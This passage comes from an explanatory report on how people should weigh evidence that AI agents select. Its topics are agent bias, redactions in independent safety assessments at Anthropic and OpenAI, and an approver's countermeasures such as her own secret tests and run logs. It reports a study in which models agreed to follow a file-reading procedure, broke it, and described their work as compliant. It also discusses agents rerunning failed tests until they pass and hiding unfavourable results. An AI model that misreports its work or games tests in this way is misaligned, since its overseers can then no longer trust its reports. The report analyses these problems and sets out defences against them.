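Clearer instructions also helped. GLM-5.2 found harm from the vaccine in 12 percent of runs at first, 28 percent when the instructions specified the effect to estimate, and 46 percent when they also identified which variables came after the exposure. It found harm from alcohol in every run, whichever instructions it had. The data were synthetic. Nobody questioned the agents while they worked, and a knowledgeable user might have caught more of these errors.

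A reader who sees only the final estimate can't tell that the agent's beliefs helped to choose it. If she shares those beliefs, she will count them twice, once in her own prior and once in evidence that favors them. This bias can also make approval less likely, for example when an agent doubts a sound but unusual proposal.

### Reports of work that the agent did not do

Some agents misreport their own procedure. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) instructed six models to open files one at a time. Under default conditions, none did so in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction all ten times and broke it each time. When Shin removed the tools that allowed shortcuts, compliance rose to about 75 percent.

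Nine people who read only the agents' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed its instructions. Shin argues from information theory that no reader could tell those sessions from the others by the text alone. That holds only if agents write the same thing whether or not they followed the procedure. The claim "I read each file" is then as uninformative as a phrase that the firm attaches to all 100 applications. A reader can find the difference in the log of the agent's actions, because the surrounding software writes the log, not the agent.

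The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. An agent could also omit the result an approver most needs without intending to influence her, because it did not recognise that the result was important.

### How people read facts that an algorithm chose

How much selected evidence misleads a person depends partly on whether she considers why it was selected. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that picks a few true facts about each case for a person who lacks the time to read all the facts. A "sophisticated" reader also draws conclusions from the choice of facts, while a "naive" reader treats them as if the algorithm had picked them without looking at the case.

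Guo and Spiess's algorithm is meant to help the person decide well, but it can still fail her badly if it is designed for the wrong kind of reader. For example, a hiring algorithm could show an applicant's address if he is suitable and his date of birth if he is not. A sophisticated reader who knows this code learns whether he is suitable, while a naive one learns almost nothing. Finding the best selection for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

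A test of this method used data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis area, with a mathematical model in place of human readers. When the algorithm chose up to ten facts separately for each home, the loss from errors was less than half what it was when every home had the same facts shown. The simulated readers did better with ten chosen facts than with all 43 facts other than the price, because some of the extra facts would have misled them. Omitting facts can therefore help a reader when the selector shares her aims.

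Guo and Spiess acknowledge that an algorithm whose aims differ from the decision-maker's could use the same freedom against her. But it could only choose among true facts, whereas a language model summarizing the facts in its own words may also get them wrong. An approver is therefore safer with the original test results than with an agent's description of them.

The simulation doesn't show how well real people would decide. Guo and Spiess cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Those studies cover many kinds of AI help, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how people decide from facts an AI selected.

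### What developers can remove from assessors' reports

Governments and the public face the same problem with outside testing of AI models. They have to judge a developer's safety from reports by assessors who have seen more than the developer will let them publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what the team's six members publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

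The first results came out three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. By contrast, METR reported no important redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, except those explicitly noted in the report.

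METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, unlike the doctors who didn't know about the missing antidepressant trials. They can't assume the missing evidence is unfavourable, because a company with nothing to hide about safety would also want to keep its methods from competitors. They mostly have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

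Anthropic does not control METR's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same episode shows how much a true statement can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched the company's best guess but didn't tell readers how close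 that guess was to two.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay may protect users while a flaw remains unfixed. But anyone who has to decide before publication is in the same position as if the company had hidden the finding.

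Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of the four. Its staff will spend six weeks studying OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI may decline requests for further access and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

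Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This rule applies whether the results are good or bad, so readers can infer nothing from the silence and keep their prior. By contrast, OpenAI has discretion over redactions and could remove mainly unfavourable findings, which gives a sceptical reader some reason to be suspicious of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from safety researchers. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Limits on access can matter more than redactions, because assessors can't warn readers about evidence they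 don't know exists.

### What the approver can change

The maintainer can choose the tests herself. If her own test passes 90 percent of sound changes and 5 percent of flawed ones, she approves 54 sound changes and 2 flawed ones, for a net gain of 36. The agent's best test gives her no net gain, so even a fairly crude test of her own is better. Her test stops being better if it passes more than 15 percent of flawed changes, because a pass then leaves her less than 90 percent sure that the change is sound. She has to design the test herself, and she loses the 6 sound changes that fail it. She may also need to keep some of the tests secret, since an agent that knows them could write flawed changes that pass.

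If the agent chooses the tests, the person approving the work can insist on a log of every run. If the software running the agent records them all, the log would show her whether the agent had secretly repeated a failed test until it passed, like the company that hid its failed tries.

Reading logs takes time and can make her too strict. Many software tests occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the change. If a sound change fails one run in twenty by chance, 23 percent of sound changes will have at least one failure in five runs. If she rejected every change with a failed run, she would lose about 14 of the 60 sound changes. She can reduce this loss by deciding beforehand how many runs to require and how many must succeed.

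A log may still have gaps, and the maintainer has to decide how to read them. Her prior is 60 percent, so she rejects a change that comes without evidence, even if she thinks the agent left it out for innocent reasons. The decision is harder for a reviewer who approves by default. Suppose 95 of 100 changes are sound, technical faults remove the results for one in ten of the sound changes, and the agent hides the results for all 5 flawed ones. Only 66 percent of the changes with missing results are sound, so a reviewer with a threshold of 90 percent should reject them all. She loses 9.5 sound changes and avoids 5 false approvals. At that threshold, one false approval is as bad as losing nine sound changes, so she is better off by the equivalent of 35.5 sound changes than if she had approved them.

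Finally, she can fix her standard in advance. If she commits to approving only changes that are at least 98 percent likely to be sound, an agent that wants approval and can test without cost will let only 1.2 flawed changes through, and she comes out 49 ahead. But she must then reject a change she considers 95 percent likely to be sound. If testing is expensive, the agent's owner may also give up on some sound changes, as the drug company did with good drugs.

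A binding standard also works only if the agent responds to it. The prosecutor redesigns his investigation when the judge becomes stricter, but a deployed model's policy is fixed. The person approving its work therefore has to include the new standard in the model's instructions and check that its tests improve. If they don't, a pass still leaves her only 90 percent sure that a change is sound, which is below the standard, so she rejects every change, including the 60 sound ones.
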